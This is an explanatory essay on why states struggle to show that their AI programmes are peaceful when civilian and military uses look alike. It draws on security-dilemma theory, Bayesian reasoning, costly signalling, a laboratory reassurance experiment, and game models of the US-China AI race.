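# Why states struggle to prove that their AI is peaceful when civilian and military uses look alike

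## Peaceful states, dual-use technology and the problem of reading intentions

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications, and a state that owns one can find it hard to show its rivals which application it intends. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a current example. Suppose a state builds a very large data centre, full of specialised chips, to train and run AI models for its banks, hospitals and factories, and truthfully says so in public. A rival government can photograph the site from orbit and estimate its electricity supply, but it still has to judge what the site is for, because the same chips could help an army design missiles. If the rival wrongly assumes the purpose is civilian, it may fall behind in a military contest it did not know had begun, but wrongly assuming a military purpose would make an opponent out of a harmless neighbour.

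*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kot, 2025), opens with the United States' decision on 7 October 2022 to restrict exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department argued that the Chinese army had used supercomputers to improve the design and testing of its weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. American officials insisted that the restrictions targeted the army, not the economy. One analyst quoted in the thesis did not believe them, because the economic damage looked far larger than the military concern. Both sides had a point, since it is hard to keep chips from an army without also keeping them from the civilian economy.

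### The security dilemma

No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, a condition political scientists call anarchy, so each state has to look after its own safety. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses the term "security dilemma", which John Herz coined in 1950, for the fact that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. German leaders believed it left their own trade and colonies at Britain's mercy. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis agrees that the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but he thinks the British often overlooked how their own ships looked from Germany.

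This can happen even if no one wants a war. Jervis illustrates the point with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters will all eat well if every man holds his post until they trap the stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, but one who doubts a companion, or thinks that the companion doubts him, may still go for the rabbit. States are worse off than the hunters in one respect, because a government that accepts the present order cannot bind its successors. Its rivals therefore have to worry about what it will want in ten years as well as what it wants now.

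Jervis uses two variables to explain why the dilemma is much worse in some circumstances than in others. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, which means roughly whether it is easier to take another state's territory or to hold one's own. The second is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* combines these variables to describe four "security worlds".

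| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | The most dangerous world. A state can protect itself only with forces that threaten its neighbours, and striking first pays. | The dilemma persists in a milder form. Defensive arms still look threatening, but they add more to their owner's safety than they take from anyone else's. |
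| **Observers can tell them apart** | A peaceful state can arm without looking like an aggressor, and an aggressor's arms give warning. Aggression may still succeed. | The safest world. Peaceful states can buy forces that menace nobody, and attack is a poor bet. |

Being able to tell offensive forces from defensive ones helps so much because it lets other states infer a state's intentions from what it buys. A state that spends its money on fixed forts and coastal guns can do little to its neighbours, so one that insists on heavy mobile artillery gives them reason to question its intentions. Neville Chamberlain reasoned this way in January 1939, when Mussolini told him that Hitler's arms programme was defensive. Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms.

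Even weapons, though, are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles seem clearly defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to arrive. Aggressors also need protection, and Hitler built a line of forts. A state that does not plan aggression may still want offensive arms, because it may have promised to help an ally by attacking or may need to retake ground lost in the opening weeks of a war. And where offence has a very large advantage, purely defensive protection costs too much, which makes the lower left corner of the table somewhat less reassuring. Jervis concedes all this but still sides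 with Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, who told the sceptics that practical people could see which things fell well to one side of the line even if it could not be drawn exactly.

### Status-quo and revisionist states

In this theory, the rival is trying to find out whether a status-quo or a revisionist state built the data centre. A status-quo state wants security within the existing order and would not use force to change it, while a revisionist state would use military advantage to change it. The rival would have much less to worry about if it knew for certain which type it faced. Intent can matter more than hardware. After Hitler's rise, for example, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed.

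Misjudging whether a rival is aggressive or merely insecure is harmful either way. Jervis argues that British governments in the 1930s, which blamed the First World War partly on needless hostility, treated Nazi Germany as an insecure power with limited grievances. Their policy would have worked well with a Germany that accepted the status quo. France had asked for extensive security in the 1920s, kept a larger army than Britain and moved quickly against German assertiveness. Jervis suspects that this approach may have fed hostility that France could have avoided.

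Real states fit the two types badly. Jervis himself describes satisfied states that expand anyway. A country that lacks raw materials for its factories may try to control the places that supply them, which is part of his explanation for Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia. Arthur Balfour complained that every few years the General Staff told him Britain had to guard a new region to protect the gateways of India, and that these gateways kept getting further from India.

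Technology makes it even harder to identify status-quo states, because a state can accept every existing border and still want to lead in technology. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, noted that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Around 2014, the United States had set out to widen its technological superiority over Russia and China, in what the Pentagon called the Third Offset strategy. Kot reviews an argument by the political scientists Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim that rising powers have to innovate to keep growing, and that dominant powers respond by cutting off their access to technology. Wanting to lead does not imply a plan to use force, so by the definitions above, either country could want primacy and still count as a status-quo state.

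That would do little to reassure its rival, since a later government with other plans might use a lead in AI. The two types therefore simplify by describing a state's willingness to use force and leaving out its ambition. This simplification is useful here because it gives the peaceful state the benefit of the doubt. If a state with no revisionist aims cannot convince its rival, a state that also wants to come first will hardly do better.

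### From offence and defence to civilian and military use

Jervis wrote mostly about fleets, forts and missiles, which were plainly military, but his article includes a few less clear cases. In a 1903 memorandum on building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, the British army judged that a British line would bring a "considerable defensive advantage" and a Russian line a "considerable offensive advantage". It did not mention the possibility that neither country would build. In 1906 the British dismissed a Russian protest about their activities in a district of Persia, arguing that the district mattered to Russia only if Russia wished to attack India's frontier or make Britain fear an attack.

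That last inference works by elimination: if a thing has no peaceful use, its owner must want it for war. The method fails for an AI data centre because data centres have real and valuable peaceful uses. Those uses do not prove that a particular centre is used peacefully, so observers lose a test that would have caught some liars and have no new one to replace it.

Around 2019, researchers on nuclear proliferation reworked the security dilemma, which had been about what kind of force a state was building, to cover cases where it is unclear whether the state is building a force at all. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations also gives its owner much of what a bomb requires, so a country can move a long way towards a weapon through a genuine energy programme. The researchers asked whether each new technology that reached the nuclear industry, such as the 3D printing of reactor parts,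 made bombs easier to produce, and whether it made an energy programme harder to tell from a weapons programme. If a technology does both, energy programmes fall under suspicion and weapons programmes become easier to disguise. Scholars of arms control later extended the idea beyond reactors to ships, aircraft, drones and cyber weapons.

Others studying US-China relations were reaching similar ideas. Meserole pointed out that armed forces had driven most earlier military technologies, whereas commerce was driving AI through a supply chain that crossed borders. Kot credits Lim and Ferguson with the phrase "technology security dilemma", for a spiral in which each country takes technological measures it considers legitimate and the other sees them as a threat. Amir Lupovici added in 2021 that a government has to choose whether to treat a rival's civilian technology as a danger, and that doing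 so may lead the rival to treat its technology the same way.

Comparing the classic dilemma with the dual-use one, Kot adds that uncertainty about civilian and military use is nested inside uncertainty about offence and defence. The rival looking at the data centre ultimately wants to know whether it will contribute to an attack, but must first find out whether the army will use it, and then what for. A builder who could prove purely civilian use would settle the immediate worry, but one who could prove only that the army's share went to air defence would still face Jervis's problem, as with the Egyptian missiles.

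In Kot's version of the security dilemma, a state responds to a rival's technology with economic measures such as export controls, rather than with arms as in the classic version. These measures protect the assets of the state that imposes them but also hold back the target's industry, and scholars disagree on whether they count as offensive or defensive.

The distinction between civilian and military goods can break down in wartime. Kot cites the 1909 Declaration of London, which sorted wartime cargo into goods for war only, goods that could serve war or peace, and goods with little use in war. Governments dropped these categories when the world wars broke out, because in a total war any imported resource frees another for the army. Proof of civilian use would therefore do little to reassure a rival that already expects a total war. The problem of telling uses apart matters most in the wide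 range of situations short of that, where governments still distrust each other but would act differently if they knew more.

### What makes a use easy or hard to identify

Distinguishability is how easily an outside state can tell civilian from military use of a technology. It varies widely between technologies, and scholars of arms control divide it into four attributes: physical properties, development pathway, deployment patterns and speed of conversion. Ships are highly distinguishable on all four.

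A battleship's size, shape and materials distinguish it from a cargo ship at a glance. Its development also differs, because naval shipyards use different designs and production methods from merchant yards, and switching a yard from one to the other is costly. Deployment patterns supply more evidence, since merchant ships follow trade routes between commercial ports and a battle fleet has little reason to. Speed of conversion, or how fast an owner could turn a civilian ship into a military one, matters too. Refitting a freighter to fight takes time, and the longer it takes, the more likely somebody is to notice before the ship is ready. Navies did once disguise metal warships as merchant vessels, but the alterations were substantial and made the ships worse at fighting. This loss of fighting ability is a large part of what keeps the two categories distinct.

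The attributes sometimes conflict, and an observer then has to judge which matters most. They can also change, partly through the owner's choices. By the 1970s, the Soviet Union and the United States kept space rockets on open launch pads and long-range missiles in underground silos at isolated sites, so the two had become easy to tell apart by location even though they shared much of their engineering. Other technologies are much harder to distinguish. Many military drones look the same as civilian ones, and some lethal biological agents with peaceful uses are microscopic. An observer can tell far less about the purpose of a data centre by looking at it than about the purpose of a ship by looking at its hull.

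Integration is a separate attribute that measures how widely a technology is used across a country's armed forces and civilian economy. It is high for drones and low for nuclear technology. The more widely a technology is used, the more likely an inspector examining it is to see unrelated secrets.

Kot identifies two effects of low distinguishability. A revisionist state can pass off military use as civilian, and a status-quo state has a hard time persuading anyone that it is peaceful, because its rival cannot confidently infer from what it sees that the technology will stay out of military hands. Both effects arise because the two states' data centres look alike. The revisionist sacrifices almost nothing for its disguise, since it doesn't need the sort of refit that spoiled the warships. The status-quo state loses evidence that might have shown that it was peaceful. Even complete honesty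 about its data centre can't replace that evidence, because a government with military plans could have built the same one and described it in the same words.

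## Why a promise of civilian use tells a rival little

A rival that photographs a new data centre from orbit already has an opinion of the state that built it, and the photograph can only shift that opinion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival starts out 60% sure that the builder is a status-quo state, and that a status-quo state's programme looks civilian 95% of the time, with the other 5% allowing for odd purchases and bad luck. The rival also needs a figure for how often a revisionist state's programme would look civilian.

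If 60 of 100 states building a technology are status-quo states and 40 are revisionists, a rival starts with a belief of 0.60 that any one of them is a status-quo state. Suppose 57 of the status-quo states look civilian. If civilian and military uses are easy to tell apart, revisionists might look civilian 10% of the time, so 4 of them would. Status-quo states would then run 57 of the 61 civilian-looking programmes, and a rival that sees one could raise its belief to about 0.93. If the uses are hard to tell apart and revisionists look civilian 90% of the time, 36 of them would. Status-quo states would then run 57 of 93 civilian-looking programmes, and the rival's belief would rise only to about 0.61.

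The rival may have the same photograph in both cases, but the cases differ in how easily a state with military plans could have produced the scene in it. The rival starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, that the state is status-quo rather than revisionist. It multiplies those odds by the ratio of how often a status-quo state would produce this evidence to how often a revisionist state would. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. The ratio is 9.5 when the technology is easy to read and about 1.06 when it is hard to read.

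A bare promise of civilian use has a likelihood ratio of 1, or very near it, because a revisionist state will make it as readily as any other. The rival's belief therefore stays at 0.60. Taking more photographs does not help much either. Ten independent photographs would raise the belief to about 0.72, but the photographs aren't independent, because a building that hides military work in one will probably hide it in the next.

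A rival still learns something when a programme looks military. In the hard-to-read case, 3 of the 60 status-quo programmes look military by accident, and so do 4 of the 40 revisionist ones. A rival that sees a military-looking programme lowers its belief that the state is peaceful from 0.60 to 3 in 7, or about 0.43. With these numbers, looking innocent raises that belief by one percentage point, while a single mishap lowers it by 17.

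The quality of the evidence matters little to an ally, because it already trusts the builder. An ally that starts out 95% sure of the builder's good intentions would rise to 99% on good evidence and stay at about 95% on poor evidence. Losing the ability to tell civilian from military use therefore leaves the ally about 4 percentage points less confident than it would otherwise be, and the rival about 32 points less confident.

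### Signals a liar would not copy

A promise is informative only if a liar would hesitate to make it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can meet this condition. They can tie their hands by making a commitment that voters and other domestic audiences will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending up front on something such as mobilising troops. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) points out that leaders who tie their hands and mean to keep their word never face the penalty, whereas honest and dishonest leaders alike bear sunk costs.

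A peaceful state would benefit from tying its hands, so that it would be punished for breaking its promise, but Yoder finds few ways to do this. Voters who would punish a leader for backing down from a threat may not mind a broken promise of restraint towards a rival, especially if they are hawkish. Two experiments seemed to show that leaders could reassure others by risking their reputation at home, but attempts to replicate both results failed. Allies might punish a state that broke its word, but they would have to matter to that state and be able to leave it. Few allies would object to a partner taking a harder line against a common rival.

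The political scientist Andrew Kydd has suggested that leaders could publicly embrace a pacifist ideology. As Yoder notes, that would also restrain them against all their other enemies. Fearon doubted that leaders could bind themselves over the long run, because leaders and circumstances change.

The remaining signals burden every state that sends them. Such a signal separates the two types of state only if being trusted is worth more than the burden to the status-quo state and less than the burden to the revisionist. Suppose, again for illustration, that trust is worth 10 to each.

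| Signal | Cost to the status-quo state | Cost to the revisionist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a distinct weapon | 2 | 15 | Only the status-quo state does it, so the signal separates |
| Promising civilian-only AI | 2 | 3 | Both do it, so they pool |
| Giving up AI altogether | 12 | 25 | Neither does it, so they pool |

A state might scrap a class of heavy bomber to earn a rival's trust. A status-quo state has little use for the bombers and can easily give them up, but a revisionist state whose plans depend on them would rather keep them and go without the trust. When the rival sees the bombers scrapped, it learns that the state is a status-quo one.

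A promise to use AI only for civilian purposes does little to reassure a rival, because a revisionist state can make the promise, keep its data centres and let its army use them anyway. Once the rival realises this, it stops trusting the promise, whoever makes it. Peaceful and revisionist states alike still have to make the promise, because refusing would look like an admission of military intent.

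In the example, the status-quo state would not give up AI altogether to show that it is peaceful, because it wants AI for its hospitals and factories and would lose more by going without than it would gain by being trusted. Giving up AI would be convincing, since a state without AI could not be hiding military AI and no revisionist would copy it. The state is willing to make only a smaller gesture, which a revisionist can copy.

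The revisionist's expected loss of 3 from making the promise depends heavily on how likely it is to be caught cheating. Suppose military use of AI is worth 30 to it, and it loses that value only if someone discovers the cheating. With a one in ten chance of discovery, it loses 3 on average. With an even chance, it loses 15, as much as it would by giving up the weapon, and the same promise would distinguish the two states. The promise starts to distinguish them when the chance of discovery reaches one in three, or somewhat less if discovery also destroys the trust that the promise had earned.

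Yoder shows that many real gestures of restraint harm the honest states that make them. A state that cuts its forces becomes more vulnerable to third parties as well as to the rival it is trying to reassure. An arms control treaty is convincing only if it favours the other side, because a revisionist state would also sign one that favoured itself.

Buying only defensive weapons does not reliably show that a state is peaceful, even when those weapons are recognisable and the most efficient way to arm. An honest state loses nothing by buying only them, but many revisionist states would do the same because it is efficient. Only the most extreme revisionists would reveal themselves by buying other weapons.

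### Building trust from small stakes

Kydd's 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, treats reassurance as a process in which two states build trust in stages, beginning with matters small enough to risk. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain his model and turn it into a game played for money. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, see each other's choice, and then choose again. The stakes of the second round are fixed, while those of the first range from a small fraction of the second round's stakes to twice as much.

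In the second round, a peaceful player gets a dollar if both players cooperate and 67 cents for cheating a cooperator. For a revisionist, these two payoffs are reversed. A player of either type gets 33 cents if both defect, and nothing if it cooperates and is cheated. Both types therefore lose the same amount from misplaced trust, but only a revisionist earns more by cheating a cooperator than by cooperating.

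A revisionist that fakes cooperation in the first round loses about 33 cents, scaled by the first-round stakes, whatever the other player does. But it may fool a peaceful player into cooperating in the second round, and can then take a dollar instead of 33 cents. Faking is therefore worthwhile only if the ratio of first-round to second-round stakes is less than twice the probability that the other player is peaceful.

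If that probability is one in three, the revisionist stops faking once the first-round stakes pass about two-thirds of the second-round stakes. By the same arithmetic, a peaceful player will risk cooperating until the first-round stakes are about double the second-round stakes. A player who cooperates when the stakes are between those limits must therefore be peaceful.

Kydd concluded from this that peaceful states can always find some signal that reassures, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", provided that they start small enough. The payoffs above support this, but they also show a practical difficulty. If each player thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the other is peaceful, the first-round stakes must be between 0.20 and 0.25 of those in the second round. Two suspicious governments would have to find that narrow range without being able to measure the stakes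 precisely.

AI poses a more basic problem for the model, because Kydd's players always see what the other did in the first round, while a rival looking at a data centre can't always tell who uses it. Even if the status-quo state cooperates by keeping the army out and the revisionist state defects by letting it in, both data centres may still look civilian nine times out of ten. The two states have behaved differently, as the theory requires, but the rival's belief about which kind of state it faces hardly changes.

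### Proof about today and doubts about tomorrow

Better observation would solve only part of this problem. Even if an inspector proved that every chip in the data centre was working for hospitals this morning, the owner might be able to switch them to missile design by next week. A revisionist state that did not need its missiles yet could then pass the inspection without hiding anything, because its conduct today would really be peaceful. The ratio in Bayes' rule falls back towards 1, and the proof is only weak evidence of how the chips will be used next week. Navies used to avoid this difficulty because refitting ships was slow.

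In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage defines a benign developer partly by outsiders' confidence that it has no current plan to harm others on purpose. They should also be confident that they would see any change of plan early enough to respond, a condition that is harder to meet when conversion to military use is faster. Brundage allows that a decisive signal may require a state to give up flexibility it is unwilling to lose, which would put it in the position of the status-quo state in the bottom row of the table.

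Changes in relative power make the future even harder to predict. While a rising state is weaker than its neighbours, it has good reason to behave well, whatever its aims. A revisionist state in this position also has a motive to pretend its aims are peaceful, since revealing them early might provoke its neighbours into stopping its rise.

Yoder applies this to China in the early 2000s, when it had done little to challenge the existing order. Some American observers noted that a hostile China would have been just as cooperative, because cooperation let it avoid containment and keep growing. China's good behaviour was therefore weak evidence of peaceful intentions, even if it had them, and the United States hedged against China.

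Past quarrels can be just as misleading. In the late nineteenth century, the United States protected its industries and argued repeatedly with Britain over the Western Hemisphere. These disputes mattered far more to the Americans than to the British. As American power grew, the disputes were settled in America's favour, and the two countries wanted much the same things elsewhere. By contrast, Britain underestimated Nazi Germany's ambitions, and German leaders encouraged this mistake by claiming that they only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans.

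### Can great powers know each other's intentions?

Offensive realists hold that great powers can never be confident of each other's intentions, so states have to act as if the worst were true. On this view, the type of technology hardly matters. John Mearsheimer, who wrote *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), is a leading member of this school. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato, 2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it intends.

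He summarised his reasons the following year in an *International Security* policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Scholars with access to the documents still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or hegemony. Knowing a state's goal might not help much, because a state that only wants security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals.

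Rosato thinks that arms purchases also reveal little, for the reasons that troubled the disarmament talks between the wars. Aggressors try to look harmless, while peaceful states sometimes try to look dangerous to deter attack. Finally, he repeats the familiar argument that a leader's successors may have different intentions, and adds that sitting leaders also change their minds, so even a perfect reading of a rival's intentions would go out of date. He concluded that intense competition between the United States and China was virtually inevitable if China completed its rise. In his later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, he defends his skepticism about reading intentions even against supposed cases of mutual trust, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906.

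Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato in *Correspondence*, in the journal that had published his article. Glaser had long argued that a very uncertain state may do better to risk cooperation, because the alternative guarantees a spiral of hostility with a country that might have been harmless. Kydd's theory provides a different argument against the pessimists. If peaceful states make certain moves more often than revisionist states do, a rational government that sees one of those moves has learned something and cannot go on assuming the worst. Yoder and Haynes go further and call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states.

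On the general question, Bayes' rule supports Glaser and Kydd's view. Rosato gives good reasons to think that certainty is unattainable, but a government can sensibly treat a rival differently at a probability of 0.93 than at 0.61. A suspicious state can also improve its evidence. Yoder describes models in which a declining power applies limited containment whatever the rising power does, so that a revisionist gains less by pretending to be peaceful. The declining power could instead pull back from a region and watch what the other does with its new freedom.

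Kydd goes too far in the other direction, though. He wrote that suitable signals will always be available, and that if reassurance fails, the natural interpretation is that at least one side was not peaceful. On that reading, we would wrongly judge the status-quo state in the table not to be peaceful, when it failed because the signal it could bear to send was too easy to copy. Yoder, who thinks reassurance is difficult but possible, notes that others often cannot tell whether the leading weapons of an era are defensive.

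The pessimists may be nearly right about AI, though mostly not for the reason they give. They blame anarchy, which affects every technology. With AI, much of the difficulty comes from how little outsiders can see and how quickly the owner could change its use, and both could improve or get worse. Rosato's strongest argument is the one about future leaders, and better monitoring would answer it only if it gave enough warning of a change.

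The competition between the United States and China since 2015 fits Rosato's forecast, but it does not settle the dispute. Yoder points out that models of reassurance also predict costly hedging short of war when power is shifting.

### Reassurance in the laboratory

The argument so far assumes that governments reason well. Yoder and Haynes tested whether real people respond to signals as Kydd's rational players do. They ran the two-round game at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. The 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations. Players were paired at random for each game. They knew their own type, but about their partner they knew only the odds of being peaceful, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. First-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. Between rounds, the players saw each other's move, guessed the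 other's type for a 50-cent prize and stated how confident they were.

The researchers designed the game to favour cooperation. Under Kydd's model, two peaceful players should always have ended up cooperating in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes.

As Kydd expected, cooperation was a more reliable sign that a player was peaceful when the stakes were higher. At the lowest stakes, peaceful players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves, so such a move was weak evidence. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85%. Players also raised their trust more when cooperation had been riskier. Pairs of peaceful players did best at middling stakes, where cooperative moves were both fairly common and fairly believable.

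The results still fell far short of what the model allowed. With all levels of trust combined, second-round cooperation between peaceful players peaked at just over 40%. Even when both players began with two-in-three odds that the other was peaceful, cooperation never passed 54%. When those odds were one in three and the stakes were middling, 60 to 80% of peaceful pairs ended in conflict. These results count against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust need not matter, though his model does imply that the workable range of stakes shrinks as trust falls, which makes that range easier to miss.

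Some of the conflict did not serve even the players' own interests. When cooperating in the first round had the higher expected payoff for a peaceful player, 43.4% still defected. In one high-trust version, cooperating then had an expected payoff of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for defecting.

The needless defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65% of the time compared with 79% for those who cooperated. After seeing a partner cooperate, their trust rose by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes take this as limited support for offensive realism as a description of how some people think. Many other players risked cooperating, so the game's structure cannot have forced everyone to assume the worst.

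The players were students playing for a dollar, and the researchers accept that foreign ministry officials may reason better, which would make their estimates of failure too high. But the players always knew whether their partner had cooperated, while a government watching a data centre does not. The experiment therefore measures how much mistrust remains when the evidence about conduct is perfect. It does not directly measure how much more would remain if the evidence were poor.

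Evidence from other experiments is thin. *Quick on the Draw*, a study of how Americans interpret costly signals, notes that most earlier work had tested hostile signals, such as shows of resolve, and that few studies had tested reassurance. One exception is *Price of Peace* (2020), a set of survey experiments by Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun on the nuclear deal with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, and costly signals pushed opinions further apart. By Bayes' rule, a good signal should instead move doubters further, because people who already trust a country have little room to become more trusting.

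## How doubt leads two peaceful states to compete

A government that is only 61% sure its rival is peaceful must still choose whether to show restraint with its own AI or compete. Restraint here means keeping its most capable systems out of military hands and not rushing to build better ones. Suppose two status-quo states face this choice and value the outcomes in the same way. Mutual restraint is worth 4 to each, and mutual competition is worth 2 to each. If only one competes, it gets 3, because it has paid for a military lead it has little use for, and the other gets 0. Rousseau's stag hunters had the same preferences, and game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

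Let t be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint earns 4 if the rival restrains and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 4t on average. Competing earns 3 if the rival restrains and 2 if the rival competes, so it is worth 3t + 2(1 − t), or 2 + t. Restraint is at least as good as competing when 4t is at least 2 + t, so the trust threshold for these payoffs is t = two-thirds.

If peaceful rivals always restrain themselves and revisionists never do, t equals the belief that the rival is peaceful. That belief could be 0.93 when civilian and military uses were easy to tell apart, which is above the threshold, but it was only 0.61 when they were hard to tell apart, which is below it. At 0.61, restraint is worth 2.44 and competing is worth 2.61, so a peaceful government slightly prefers to compete, even though it still thinks its rival is probably peaceful.

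The threshold depends on how the loss from misplaced trust compares with the gain from justified trust. Here, a state that restrains itself while its rival competes scores 2 points less than if it had competed too. A state that restrains itself when its rival does too scores 1 point more than if it had cheated. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is two-thirds. If lone restraint scored −4 instead of 0, the loss would be 6 points and the threshold would rise to six-sevenths, or about 0.86.

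### Trusting that one is trusted

But a peaceful rival makes the same calculation, and will compete if it doesn't trust the other state enough. Suppose state A is 93% sure that state B is peaceful, but sees only a 70% chance that a peaceful B trusts A enough to hold back. The probability that B restrains is then 0.93 × 0.70, or about 0.65, so A competes even though it has little doubt that B is peaceful. To restrain, A would need to put the chance that a peaceful B trusts it at about 72%, or at 92% if restraining while B competes scored −4.

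This makes it hard for one state to solve the problem by being open. If A's programme is easy to assess and B's is not, B may be 93% sure that A is peaceful while A is only 61% sure about B. A will then compete, and if B can work that out, it will compete too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, concludes that the United States and China would need ways to verify each other's commitments and common knowledge of the dangers, meaning that each side knows the dangers, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

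### When AI looks decisive

The more decisive a state thinks AI could be, the more it stands to lose if it alone holds back. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the fear that advanced AI would give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way indefinitely through every lever of power. They doubt this is possible, but other governments may fear it anyway.

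The fear that AI will give one state overwhelming power also makes reassurance less believable. The United States behaves as it does today partly because other countries can push back, so its present conduct is a poor guide to what it would do if they could not. Patell and Guest add that the prospect of overwhelming power might change what American leaders want. States that believe AI will be decisive therefore need more trust in each other to avoid competing, but have less reason for it.

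Katzke and Futerman (2024) give an example in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose American leaders think they have a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, an AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every mental task. They think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one, they will build, because a 10% risk of losing control is better than a 20% risk of China building one. Holding back would make sense only if they were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too.

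Scholars disagree about how much a state would lose by falling behind. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a large lead in AI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could hide its missiles or find other ways to deliver its nuclear weapons. If he is right, −4 is much too low a score for a nuclear power that holds back alone. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a groundless fear of a disarming strike could still provoke an attack. Doubt about the technology can also help, as Patell and Guest note, because a government that thinks a decisive advantage is unlikely, or would be temporary, needs less reassurance.

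### The spiral

Real states, unlike those described so far, decide more than once and watch each other between decisions. Suppose A and B are both peaceful and each begins 75% sure that the other is peaceful, which is enough for restraint. Then A learns that B's army has rented time in a commercial data centre. A can no longer assume that B's civilian AI is harmless, so it starts counting the chips in B's banks and hospitals as part of B's military strength. Something like this happened after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

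A can respond by speeding up its own programme or by obstructing B's, for instance with export controls. B then has to judge whether A is aggressive or frightened. If B thinks that a revisionist state would act this way 90% of the time and a frightened peaceful state 50% of the time, the probability it assigns to A being peaceful falls from 0.75 to 0.625. That is just below the threshold, so B starts competing, and A concludes that it was right to worry.

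B's belief that A is peaceful falls much further if B cannot imagine that anyone would fear it. Because B knows that it is peaceful, it may think a peaceful A would respond like this only 10% of the time, which lowers its belief to 0.25. Jervis saw the same failure of imagination in how the British thought about their own fleet.

Competition can also deprive states of evidence that might have led them to stop competing. States can learn a good deal from markets about what each other's AI can do, and Meserole warned in 2018 that the United States and China would lose this information if they fully separated their AI industries. Each would then know less about the other's capabilities just as it had become more suspicious.

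### Why a prisoner's dilemma is different

Enough trust produces restraint in an assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, the game many people use to describe the AI race. The table compares these two games with a third, "deadlock", in which both sides would rather race than pause together.

| A state's score if | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 2 |
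| It competes alone | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Both compete | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Its choice if certain that the rival will restrain** | Restrain | Compete | Compete |

The assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for competing alone rises from 3 to 5. Both states still prefer mutual restraint to mutual competition, but each does better by competing whatever the other does. Perfect proof of the rival's peaceful intentions would not help, because a state would use it to cheat safely. Inspection could still help if it led to punishment that made cheating less attractive.

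Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development has this structure. His main evidence is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons. This is weak support, both because the article is a preliminary working paper and because a war between two countries reveals little about whether two peaceful ones would hold back if they trusted each other. Dasdan also treats Jervis's security dilemma as a case in which a state does better by arming, whatever others do, although Jervis used the stag hunt to show how doubt alone could ruin cooperation.

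### What the formal models add

Which game the states are in depends largely on how dangerous racing is. Abraham and colleagues model two countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each can proceed at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. Suppose coming first is worth 10 points and coming second 2. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances, but one that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. That increase is worth 2 points, a quarter of the difference between coming first and coming second. If acceleration also exposes both countries to a danger equivalent to losing 1 point, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger is equivalent to losing 3 points, they are in an assurance game.

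The trust threshold in this model is the benefit of accelerating alone divided by the shared danger. With a benefit of 2 and a danger of 3, the threshold is two-thirds. Doubling the danger to 6 would halve it to one-third, while a larger benefit would raise it. If the benefit equalled the danger, the threshold would be 1, and complete trust would be only just enough.

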